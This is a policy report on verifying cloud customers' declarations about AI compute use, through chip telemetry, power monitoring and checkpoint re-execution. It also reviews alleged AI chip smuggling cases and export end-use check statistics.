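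The declaration may still be false in every other respect. The formula constrains only the product of parameters and tokens, so the same computation could train 50 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, or 300 billion on 5 trillion. Network records might narrow this down a little, since 15 trillion tokens of text take up tens of terabytes and a 100-billion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up about 200 gigabytes. The figures also don't show that the model is for customer service, because a customer that wanted a model for writing malware, or for a military client, could truthfully give the same two numbers.

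The last customer writes "AI research". Any pattern of use fits that description, including leaving the chips idle, so the provider cannot later check it against a bill. Many honest customers would probably prefer this answer, because it keeps their plans private and they do not yet know exactly what they will run.

The provider can therefore use this arithmetic to catch only customers that did not do it themselves, since a customer that did will choose figures that fit. That customer could also avoid stating the size of a training run by declaring inference, so the provider needs some way to tell training from inference.

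### What providers can infer without reading code or data

Heim and colleagues gave the first full account of this in 2024. They interviewed six commercial providers, read the privacy policies of others, and found that providers already hold much of the relevant data. Customers can hardly falsify their billing records. Providers also monitor power use and traffic between machines to keep the equipment working, and some record how busy each chip is. Customers could distort these technical signals by changing how their programs run, though this would probably slow the programs down.

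Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer has used, as in the sums above, while workload classification sorts a job into a type, such as large-scale training or inference. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs to stand out because they use tens of thousands of chips, keep them fairly constantly active, communicate between machines in regular patterns and exchange little data with the outside internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, has to exchange data with its users all day. The researchers suggested that providers collect a declaration, run an automated classifier on the job, and follow up where the classifier was unsure.

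The evidence at the time was limited. One classifier that Heim and colleagues cited had distinguished ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy, but researchers in this area had mostly run the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than in a commercial data center. Heim and colleagues also worried that a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

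#### Readings from the chips

In several 2026 experiments, people tested the idea more severely by trying to disguise training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, taken once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU and built a classifier to distinguish training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of training and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work, so a provider that tested 1,000 honest inference jobs once each could expect to wrongly flag around 30 of them.

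They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognize them. Its average accuracy was 95.2% on families of disguise left out of its training. It did worse when the people designing a disguise could study an earlier version of the classifier, catching between 43% and 87% of those new disguises. Training spread over several GPUs was harder to hide than training on one, with detection of at least 99.6%. That is encouraging for detecting large runs, though their largest machines had eight GPUs and the booking above has 10,000.

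These results hold only if the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the provider's underlying system. That assumption is reasonable when the provider rents out virtual machines. It is less reasonable when the customer rents bare machines and installs its own operating system, and it fails if the provider itself is under suspicion.

#### Measurements from outside the chip

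In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of an H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

The researchers also tested four ways of disguising training. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught three of them at least 99% of the time, but caught the hardest, which spread small updates thinly among ordinary inference, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for a brief dip in power as the model updated its weights raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. All of these tests used a single chip, and installing a sensor on every chip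 in a large data center would take considerable work.

A simpler way to detect large training runs would be to meter the building's power supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the rhythm of these runs, in which thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, that disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

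If a penalty of that size held at that scale, it would stretch the 26-day run in the example to between 51 and 97 days. The disguised job would overrun the booking, so disguising its power use would make the customer's bill more conspicuous. But the detection figures come from simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues note that other loads with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

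#### Checking the declared work directly

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing declarations. Its detector learned only the electrical pattern of the declared work, which was inference and idling on one H200 GPU, and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of work that matched the declaration.

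That false-alarm rate is excellent for one chip, but detectors with the same rate on 10,000 chips would give the provider more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so it would need some way to combine their outputs. Kimpson also used a small model, with 168 million parameters.

The weak point was the reference recording of declared work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 in the recording, the detector no longer detected one form of hidden training and still raised no alarm on honest work. So a provider has to know that the customer is doing only the declared work during the recording, which is what it wants to find out in the first place. If the provider makes the recording on its own machines, the pattern may not match the customer's exactly.

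The published error rates are for telling training apart from inference or non-AI work. None of these experiments tested whether a classifier can tell recommender training from language model training, which is the distinction the recommender exemption depends on. Such a classifier may well be possible, but someone would have to build it and test it against customers with a reason to cheat.

The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that models can now gain ability by doing more computation as they answer, and that training and inference may come to look more alike. Some training methods already have a model write large numbers of answers and learn from the best ones, so a good part of the "training" is inference. A customer could truthfully declare such a job as "60% inference".

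### Checking code, data and the finished model

To find out what data a model was trained on, someone has to examine the job itself. During a long run, developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a verifier could pick two neighboring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the later checkpoint. If the customer trained on different data, the weights should not match.

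Repeating a small part of the run may be enough. Re-running 1% of the 100-billion-parameter model's training would take about 26 days on 100 H200s, or a little over six hours on the original 10,000 chips. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might submit training code that writes the expected weights directly into the model, so the verifier would also have to examine the code.

Re-running parts of a training run would allow checks of almost every technical claim. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says this could verify properties including the model's design, settings and data. It also describes a stronger version in which individual chips occasionally save their share of the weights, so that a developer could not easily substitute the record of a different run. It rates the feasibility of that logging as medium and estimates that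 it is one to five years away.

Similar checks could work for inference. A verifier could rerun a random sample of a customer's requests on the declared model and see whether the answers match. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* estimates that a modest sample would need about a hundred-thousandth of the daily computation of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

The number of chips needed is therefore a minor objection. The larger one is that the developer would have to give its data, code and weights, in effect everything needed to make its product, to a data center that both sides trust. Governments might agree to this in a treaty about the most powerful models, but a company renting chips for a month would more likely go to another provider. Heim and colleagues describe providers as looking at customer data only with permission, to keep their systems running, or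 when the law compels them to.

### Confidential workloads and split jobs

Confidential computing hides the content of a job from the provider but not its size, because the provider still knows how many chips it has rented out and how much power they draw. The 18-minute fine-tuning job would look just as odd if it ran under confidential computing.

The same technology could eventually let an honest customer use a chip to prove one fact about a job, such as that it used a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues thought this promising but noted that nobody had fully validated it in commercial use. It would also work only if the customer wanted to prove the fact.

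Splitting a project between providers is harder to deal with, because each provider's calculations can match what the customer declared. If five companies each rent 2,000 chips to the same customer, each may receive an accurate declaration of a job one-fifth the size. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) distinguishes between correctness (the known chips are doing what their operator declared) and completeness (there are no chips the inspectors do not know about), both of which arms-control inspectors need to establish. A provider can try to check correctness in its own building but has almost no way to check completeness.

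For a long time, chips training one model had to exchange results constantly over very fast links, which discouraged developers from splitting a run across sites or providers. Newer methods need much less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, which its developers trained over the internet with machines that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. The paper concludes that splitting a run across providers has become much more feasible, and that detecting it will be hard unless providers share information.

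Seferis and Fist are more optimistic. They argue that regulators could probably detect split jobs, including jobs passed from one provider to the next in stages, if fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs and all of them identify their customers and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Their goal is to slow evaders so much that their models are out of date when finished, rather than to make evasion impossible. The conditions are demanding, and Seferis and Fist call the sharing of reports mainly a political problem. Front companies are a further difficulty, since matching reports by customer works only if the customer's identity is correct.

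*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends measures outside the cloud business, including whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting. It also proposes mandatory registration of any cluster above a set amount of computing power or memory.

A declaration can help a little here, because the provider can ask whether the customer is using other providers for the same model, which no billing record would show. The provider may also be able to estimate how much compute the declared model needs and compare that with the order. A customer that books 10,000 H200s for a month and declares a trillion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about nine times the compute it has ordered. It may be planning to renew, or the rest of the training may be happening elsewhere.

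### Why purpose is not a property of the computation

Even if all these obstacles disappeared and a provider could see all of a customer's code, training data and finished weights, it would not know what purpose the customer had for a large general model, despite knowing exactly what the customer had built.

For example, no company has 15 trillion tokens of conversations with its customers, so an honest developer of the customer-service model would pretrain on a broad mix of web pages, books and computer code, and specialize the model afterward. A developer working for an intelligence agency might use the same mix. If both also chose the same settings, the two jobs would be the same computation, and no instrument could tell them apart.

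The purpose can also change after the run, and changing it takes little compute. Retraining the 100-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of new material would need 6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/1,500 of the compute used in the original run. At 40% utilization, 64 H200s could do it in less than three days. Together, those chips have a TPP of about a million, far below the November threshold. They could belong to a different provider, even one in another country, in which case the original provider would not see the retraining.

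Sometimes a model can be put to a new use without further training. A general language model can both answer a shopper's question and summarize an intercepted message, and only its instructions need to change. Even a truthful declaration of purpose could therefore be a poor guide to how a model is eventually used. The customer that trained it may sell or license it, publish the weights or have them stolen. The customer might also be bought by another company, or run out of money and take a contract it had not planned on.

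Some purposes do leave traces in the content of a job. A model trained almost entirely on DNA sequences is probably meant for biology, and one trained on radar images of warships has fairly few likely users. An inspector with access to the data could learn a lot in such cases, but the same biological model might serve vaccine research or weapons research. Narrow models also tend to need less computation than general ones. Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computation, so they might never reach the size at which a provider starts asking questions.

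Difficulties like these lead some analysts to give up on controlling use. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* argues that sales of these chips will contribute to AI for prohibited military users because end-user access and end uses "cannot be feasibly controlled". That brief is about chips shipped to China, and a provider that keeps the chips can control more. But the provider is not much better placed than an exporter to control what the finished model is used for.

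### A specific declaration as a baseline

A declaration may still be useful without revealing a purpose, since Egan and Heim wanted it only as a baseline for spotting departures. Later experiments give this some support. Kimpson's detector works only if someone first specifies the permitted work. It could be set to watch for departures from "serving this model to users", but not from "AI research", because no electrical pattern corresponds to it.

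The baseline is more useful when the declaration is specific. Suppose the pretraining customer has stated 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, a 26-day run and no use of other providers. If the chips are still training at full speed in the seventh week, or the customer downloads a file several times the expected size, the provider knows that something has changed and can ask about that discrepancy. If the customer had declared only "AI research", the same events would look normal.

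Most departures from a declaration will be innocent, however. Training runs crash and restart, developers change a model's size after seeing early results, and a new client may want something different. A provider that treated every change as a sign of fraud would soon exhaust its staff and frustrate its customers. Providers would therefore have to let customers amend their declarations easily, and dishonest customers would amend theirs too. But each amendment would give the provider a dated explanation specific enough to compare with the next bill.

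The baseline also covers only what the provider can measure. Usage records can show that a job has grown, run longer than declared or switched from inference to training. But a customer that declares a general model for shop assistants, while intending it for an army from the start, can keep to every number on the form. The provider will then find no departure from the baseline, however good its monitoring is.

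Making such a customer be specific still has some value. If it declares a smaller or more innocent job than the one it wants, it has to run the declared job, pay for an expensive disguise, or risk the provider noticing the mismatch. If it lies only about purpose, it still discloses the size, which for an unusually large model is much of what a regulator wanted to know. If it names a client or a product, people outside the data center may be able to contradict it, such as the supposed client or an employee who knows who the model was really for.

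## Cases in which end-user declarations were false

The best-documented false declarations about AI chips come from sales, not rentals. In these cases the buyer named an acceptable end user in an acceptable country, and US prosecutors say the chips were meant for China. Most of the details are allegations from charging documents. A criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn statement and has to show only probable cause. A grand jury approves an indictment after hearing only the prosecution's side. At least two of these cases have led to a guilty plea, which establishes much more, though only about the person who entered it.

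### The Super Micro servers

Super Micro, a California company, builds AI servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert its servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The indictment does not charge the company.

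According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and executives at the company prepared false records naming the company as the end user, and that the company had servers repackaged and sent to China without a license.

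The $2.5 billion covers everything the buyer purchased over two years. Prosecutors give a figure for servers sent to China only for the roughly three weeks from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the two-year total, allegedly went there.

Super Micro's compliance team went to audit the servers in August 2025, months after the spring shipments, and the US Commerce Department sent its own inspectors. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas for these visits while the real servers were already in China. The buyer had rented the warehouse and controlled its contents, so counting machines there did not test the declaration against independent evidence. An auditor who asked to see the servers running would probably have learned more.

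Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas. Prosecutors also cite encrypted messages about how many servers to order, where in China to send them, and how to hide the scheme from Super Micro's compliance team and US authorities.

If the allegations are true, two of the seller's own managers helped the customer deceive the company. A compliance officer who doubted the paperwork would have been questioning an order that a co-founder wanted to fill.

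Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Reuters). The four counts were conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice (China Economic Review, 2026, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*). The March indictment had not included obstruction. Sun pleaded under an agreement with prosecutors and is expected to be sentenced on September 8, 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*).

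Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defense. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea makes it hard to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not establish what Liaw knew.

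### Two certifications for Thai buyers

In the Thailand case, the sellers asked questions before delivery. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Georgia charged three people with plotting to smuggle servers and break export controls: Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Tommy Shad English and Matthew Kelly. The prosecutors' account is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

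In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company, on behalf of a company in Thailand. Six hundred of them contained a chip that needed a license for export to China. English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that none of the servers would end up in China or another country under the stricter export rules.

English paid more than $20 million toward the order in January 2024. The same month, English asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about an upcoming compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. In February, the chip maker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The parties never completed the sale.

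In April 2024, English allegedly tried again with the same seller, this time on behalf of a second Thai company. The order was for 500 servers, and English signed an End User Certification naming the Thai company as the end user. That sale also fell through.

This is the most encouraging of the cases for anyone who relies on declarations, since no servers reached China through either order. Prosecutors say that the first purchase was not completed, but do not explicitly attribute this to the failed verification. But the seller and the chip maker had both asked who the customer really was and had received no satisfactory answer. The chip maker could not confirm that the company named on the form was the end user.

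A few months after one suspicious certification, English was able to approach the same seller with a second order, using a new company name and another signature. Prosecutors did not file charges until almost two years after that.

Much of the evidence of the defendants' intent comes from their text messages. In June 2023, Kelly wrote that a supplier needed more details about English's company, its customers and its revenue. English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." In March 2024, Zheng told Kelly to remove any mention of China from a draft message to possible partners. When Kelly said that other people had already heard similar information, Zheng answered that "no one can hold it as evidence" against them if they only talked about it.

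Police arrested Zheng on March 22, 2026, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. The charges in the complaints are accusations, and all three defendants are presumed innocent.

### Operation Gatekeeper

A false declaration can also make an export look like a domestic sale. Operation Gatekeeper is a government investigation into a network that allegedly bought Nvidia GPUs inside the United States for customers in China. One of its main public documents is a sworn statement by Tyler Fox, a special agent at BIS, supporting charges against Benlin Yuan. Yuan was president of a Virginia IT services company owned by a company in Beijing.

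According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the network bought GPUs through straw purchasers and intermediaries, who said the goods were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. If the customer really is American, the seller is not exporting anything and has no obvious reason to ask for an export license. The export paperwork allegedly described the goods as ordinary electrical parts.

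One Houston company bought at least $60 million of GPUs from a large US technology company between October 2024 and May 2025. The Houston company received at least $1.5 million directly from a Hong Kong logistics company at the center of the alleged scheme, and more through front companies. Shipping records showed that GPUs from these purchases went on to China, some through Singapore and Malaysia. The seller would have seen an order from a Texas company, but not necessarily where that company got its money.

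In May 2025, agents learned from a tip that a warehouse in New Jersey was holding pallets of GPUs bound for China. They went there two days later with an undercover agent and saw people relabeling the goods. BIS detained the shipment, and the people waiting for it came to believe the undercover agent had stolen it. One of them offered $1 million for its release, on the condition that someone inspect the goods first.

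Fox alleges that Yuan helped organize the inspectors and agreed that they should not say the goods were going to China. Yuan is also accused of directing discussions about what to tell BIS to get the shipment released, including false information about the ultimate customer. If this is right, the conspirators planned a new end-user declaration after the government had the chips. One of Yuan's employees cooperated with investigators, and Fox also draws on messages between the participants.

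The claims in the complaint against Yuan, dated November 28, 2025, are allegations. The operation had already led to guilty pleas in October 2025, when Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling and unlawful export activities.

### The Florida front company

In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with using Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, as a front to buy Nvidia GPUs and export them to China without a license. The prosecutors allege that, despite its name, the company never handled a real estate transaction.

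According to the indictment, the defendants lied about where the chips were going and routed shipments through Malaysia and Thailand. About 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips allegedly reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two later attempts to ship H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors also cite nearly $4 million in wire transfers from China.

Comparing the customer's name with its order could not have helped much in this case, because one of the four defendants ran the Alabama electronics business that allegedly supplied the GPUs. If the allegations are true, the supplier already knew what the real estate front company was for. A provider that didn't know this would surely have questioned why a real estate company wanted hundreds of AI chips.

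### The $300 million arrest

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the California computer reseller EarthMade Computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) describes an alleged scheme to send more than $300 million of restricted servers to China using "false paperwork and shipments through third countries".

According to the indictment described in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026), Lui and others bought servers through EarthMade in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China via Malaysia and Singapore. They allegedly submitted documents naming permitted end users and destinations.

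Between January and October 2024, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. Shipping companies don't usually run AI models, so anyone who had seen both these payments and the end-user documents would have had good reason to ask who was paying. A supplier would normally have seen only the documents.

In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them sent to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged co-conspirator later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone to a buyer in China, which contradicts the declared destination more directly than the payments do.

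A grand jury indicted Lui on September 29, 2026, on charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. The charges are still allegations.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was once among Nvidia's bigger customers, is the closest of these cases to the rental business. It is also the hardest case in which to tell whether anyone made a false declaration.

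The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating possible export violations in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed for an end-use check and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

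On November 23, 2026, about 17 months after that visit, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. BIS now reviews any application for a license to supply them under a presumption of denial. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026), four government departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months.

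BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies because of a "significant risk" that they are, or will become, involved in diverting advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS does not say that Megaspeed diverted any, and Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. The company says that Huang left in August 2025 and that it has opened an internal investigation. Another listed company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

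These facts fit two explanations. Megaspeed may have kept its servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, which was generally lawful at the time. If so, any statement that the servers would stay in Malaysia was true. Alternatively, some of the servers may have gone to China, which would make any such statement false and the export illegal. The US government has published neither Megaspeed's end-user statements nor the results of its June 2025 visit, so outsiders can't yet tell which explanation is right.

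### Chinese-owned suppliers in California

Two days after the Megaspeed listing, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that at least two Nvidia customers in California have Chinese owners. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies sanctions evasion, did the analysis.

RiCloud AI of San Jose belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, a Hong Kong-listed company headquartered in Shenzhen. *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and that Nvidia counts sales to it as domestic US sales. In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky, in a deal worth $120 million. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) states that Agencia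 made a profit of just $609,000 last year.

At eight chips per server, the usual number, the lease covers 2,400 chips, slightly more than INF Tech reportedly rented in Jakarta. The lease is worth almost 200 times the whisky company's annual profit in total. This mismatch should prompt questions about who will pay for the servers and who will use them, but it doesn't prove that anyone lied. Small companies sometimes change business, and Datasection was known for data analytics before it ran 20,000 GPUs. US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any violation, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026).

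The other company is Aivres, the server builder near the start of INF Tech's supply chain. It shared the name Inspur with its Chinese parent, but changed it after the US government blacklisted companies in the parent's group in March 2023. Aivres is not blacklisted. Faisal cites a New York Times analysis of trade records, which found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of that was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to Kommersant, the recipients were Megaspeed and another cloud company in Malaysia, Aolani, both of which provide AI cloud services to Chinese clients, including Alibaba.

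An honest declaration might not have raised suspicion in this chain. Aivres could truthfully call itself a California company, and a recipient could truthfully say that it would run the servers in Malaysia. The form would have needed questions about Aivres's parent and the recipient's tenants to reveal both companies' Chinese connections.

CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military*, published on December 4, 2026, found that one of Nvidia's strategic partners in Southeast Asia is partly owned by the Chinese government and works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. These ownership and business ties are not evidence that the partner lied on a form.

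### Renting abroad without lying

Before the November 2026 rule, a Chinese developer generally did not need to hide its identity to rent restricted chips abroad. INF Tech's arrangement in Jakarta was considered legal. As far as is known, the rental of Datasection's chips was too, whoever the final customer was. In early November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) still described renting abroad as one of China's two routes to Nvidia computing power.

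The aftermath of the rule suggests that some of this business was done openly. Deutscher cites a CNBC report that an "unusually high" number of Nvidia GPUs, including thousands of B300s, came up for sale after the announcement. The chips were apparently intended for data centers that served Chinese companies. Their owners seem to have planned for Chinese tenants, and at least some chose to sell when those tenants started to need a license.

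If a provider in Malaysia signed the broad attestation that BIS recommended in May 2025 and then rented a cluster to a Shanghai developer for training, its statement was false even if the rental was legal. Nobody has published evidence that this happened in the cases above, and many suppliers may never have used the attestation.

The reasons to lie are now stronger. The November rule gives large Chinese customers a motive to rent through front companies. Overseas cloud providers have a commercial motive too, because Nvidia reportedly told them to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A provider that falls short might be tempted to count a Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary as a Singaporean customer. The rental cases known so far are therefore weak evidence of how customers will behave under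 the new rule.

### Which claims were false, and what exposed them

The five sales cases can be compared directly, since prosecutors in each allege that someone misstated the end user or the destination.

| Case | What was allegedly false | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | End user | Camera footage and messages, now also Sun's guilty plea |
| Thailand | End user and destination | The chip maker's inquiries, an email thread and text messages |
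| Operation Gatekeeper | End user, destination and description of the goods | A tip, an undercover agent, a cooperating employee, messages, and payment and shipping records |
| Florida | The buyer's line of business and the destination | Payments from China |
| Lui | End user and destination | A co-conspirator's statement to an official, and payments from shipping companies |

Nobody in these cases is accused of lying about technical purpose, for example by declaring a recommender and training a language model, or by understating the size of a training run. The simplest explanation is that these buyers had nothing to gain from such a lie. A server needed a license if it was bound for China, whatever it was going to run, but not if it was bound for Thailand, so a buyer who wanted to avoid the license had to lie about the country or the customer.

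These cases do not show that customers are usually truthful about purpose. A lie about the end user eventually puts servers in the wrong country, where shipping records or a talkative partner may reveal them, but a lie about purpose leaves the chips where the customer said they would be. Sellers also had little reason to ask about training runs. The recommender exemption now gives Chinese customers a reason to misstate their workload, and none of the older cases shows how such a lie would be discovered.

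People exposed these schemes more often than paperwork did. The participants' messages are important evidence in the Super Micro, Thailand and Gatekeeper cases, and someone talked to officials in the Gatekeeper and Lui cases. Payment records helped connect American buyers with money from abroad. Physical inspections were the least effective, at least in the Super Micro case, where the defendants allegedly prepared for them. Documents were most useful when someone outside the deal checked them, as the chip maker did in Thailand.

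Some of this evidence would also exist for rented chips. A front company that rents a cluster for a concealed developer still has to take the developer's money and discuss the work with it, and the front company's employees may know whom they are working for. But no server has to cross a border, so investigators would not have customs records or diverted goods in a warehouse as evidence. They would instead need records of who logged in and where the finished model went, which a provider may not keep for long unless it is required to.

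### The schemes that nobody found

Court cases include only false declarations that were detected. A buyer who names a false end user, pays through a plausible account and avoids careless messages may never be indicted, so the cases cannot show what share of declarations are false or what share of lies succeed. Five prosecutions would look much the same whether investigators had caught nearly every large scheme or only one in twenty.

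The cases are also a skewed sample of the schemes that investigators did find. Prosecutors have to prove what a defendant knew, and messages about hiding a Chinese customer are very good evidence of that. They may drop or never bring a case if the records show only that servers went missing. Such messages are therefore probably more common in court cases than in diversion schemes generally. Prosecutors also find it easier to arrest a reseller in California than a buyer who stays in China.

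Some cases are also not yet public because enforcement takes time. Lui's alleged conduct took place in 2023 and 2024, but Lui was not arrested until October 2026. Deals from the past year may be under sealed investigation, and the first prosecution over a false declaration under the remote-access rule could be years away.

News reporting has a different bias, because journalists look for Chinese owners and unlikely customers and will find some whose declarations were accurate. Counting RiCloud or the Jakarta rental as a false declaration would make declarations look less reliable than the evidence supports. Counting only convictions would have the opposite effect. To estimate how often declarations are false, officials would need to check a sample that was not chosen because it looked suspicious. BIS's existing end-use checks come closest, although BIS chooses many of them because something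 looked wrong.

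## How often declarations prove false when checked

The US government sends officials abroad to check whether exported goods are with the party named on the paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks goods covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and the State Department checks weapons and other defense articles. Neither appears to have published results for customers who rent chips, so their figures are only indirect evidence about those customers.

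### What BIS found

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the total. BIS's summary of the year's enforcement doesn't break the checks down by region or give their results. Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025) describes an amendment that requires BIS to send congressional committees annual reports related to end-use checks.

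The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) gives more detailed results, covering 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. The bureau was already refusing licenses for sensitive goods to both countries, so its specialists looked for shipments to other places that might be sent on to them.

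Each check gets one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the end user is complying fully with the license and the rules. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorized use. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or the officer could not find it.

| Fiscal year | Checks | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified |
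|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 174 | 143 (82%) | 2 (1%) | 29 (17%) |
| 2023 | 502 | 401 (80%) | 36 (7%) | 65 (13%) |
| Both years | 676 | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) |

In its reply to the auditors, BIS said almost 20% of these checks were "non-favorable". That figure combines the last two columns, and most of it is checks that officers could not finish.

Neither column counts false declarations. A company that describes itself truthfully, receives the goods and later breaks a license condition would still be rated unfavorable. Some cases that BIS recorded as unverified look more like false end-user statements. In one, the company did not respond to BIS and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the ultimate consignee was supposed to be.

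A favorable rating can also be wrong, as the Super Micro case suggests, where replica servers were allegedly staged for inspectors. The ratings were also poorly documented. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 checks, including every unfavorable and unverified one, and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence in BIS's case system. Staff later produced documents for 79 of these, but they could not find even the officer's trip report for seven checks.

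### What the State Department found

The State Department's program, Blue Lantern, is much smaller and reports a higher rate of problems. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that the department closed more than 350 cases in fiscal year 2025 and rated 27% of them unfavorable. The law firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* gives a rate of more than one-third for 2024, and its *Defense Export Checks Find Rate of Problems Holding Steady* gives a rate of less than one-third for 2022.

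| Region | Share of checks opened, 2025 | Unfavorable, 2024 | Unfavorable, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 37% | 41.4% | 22% |
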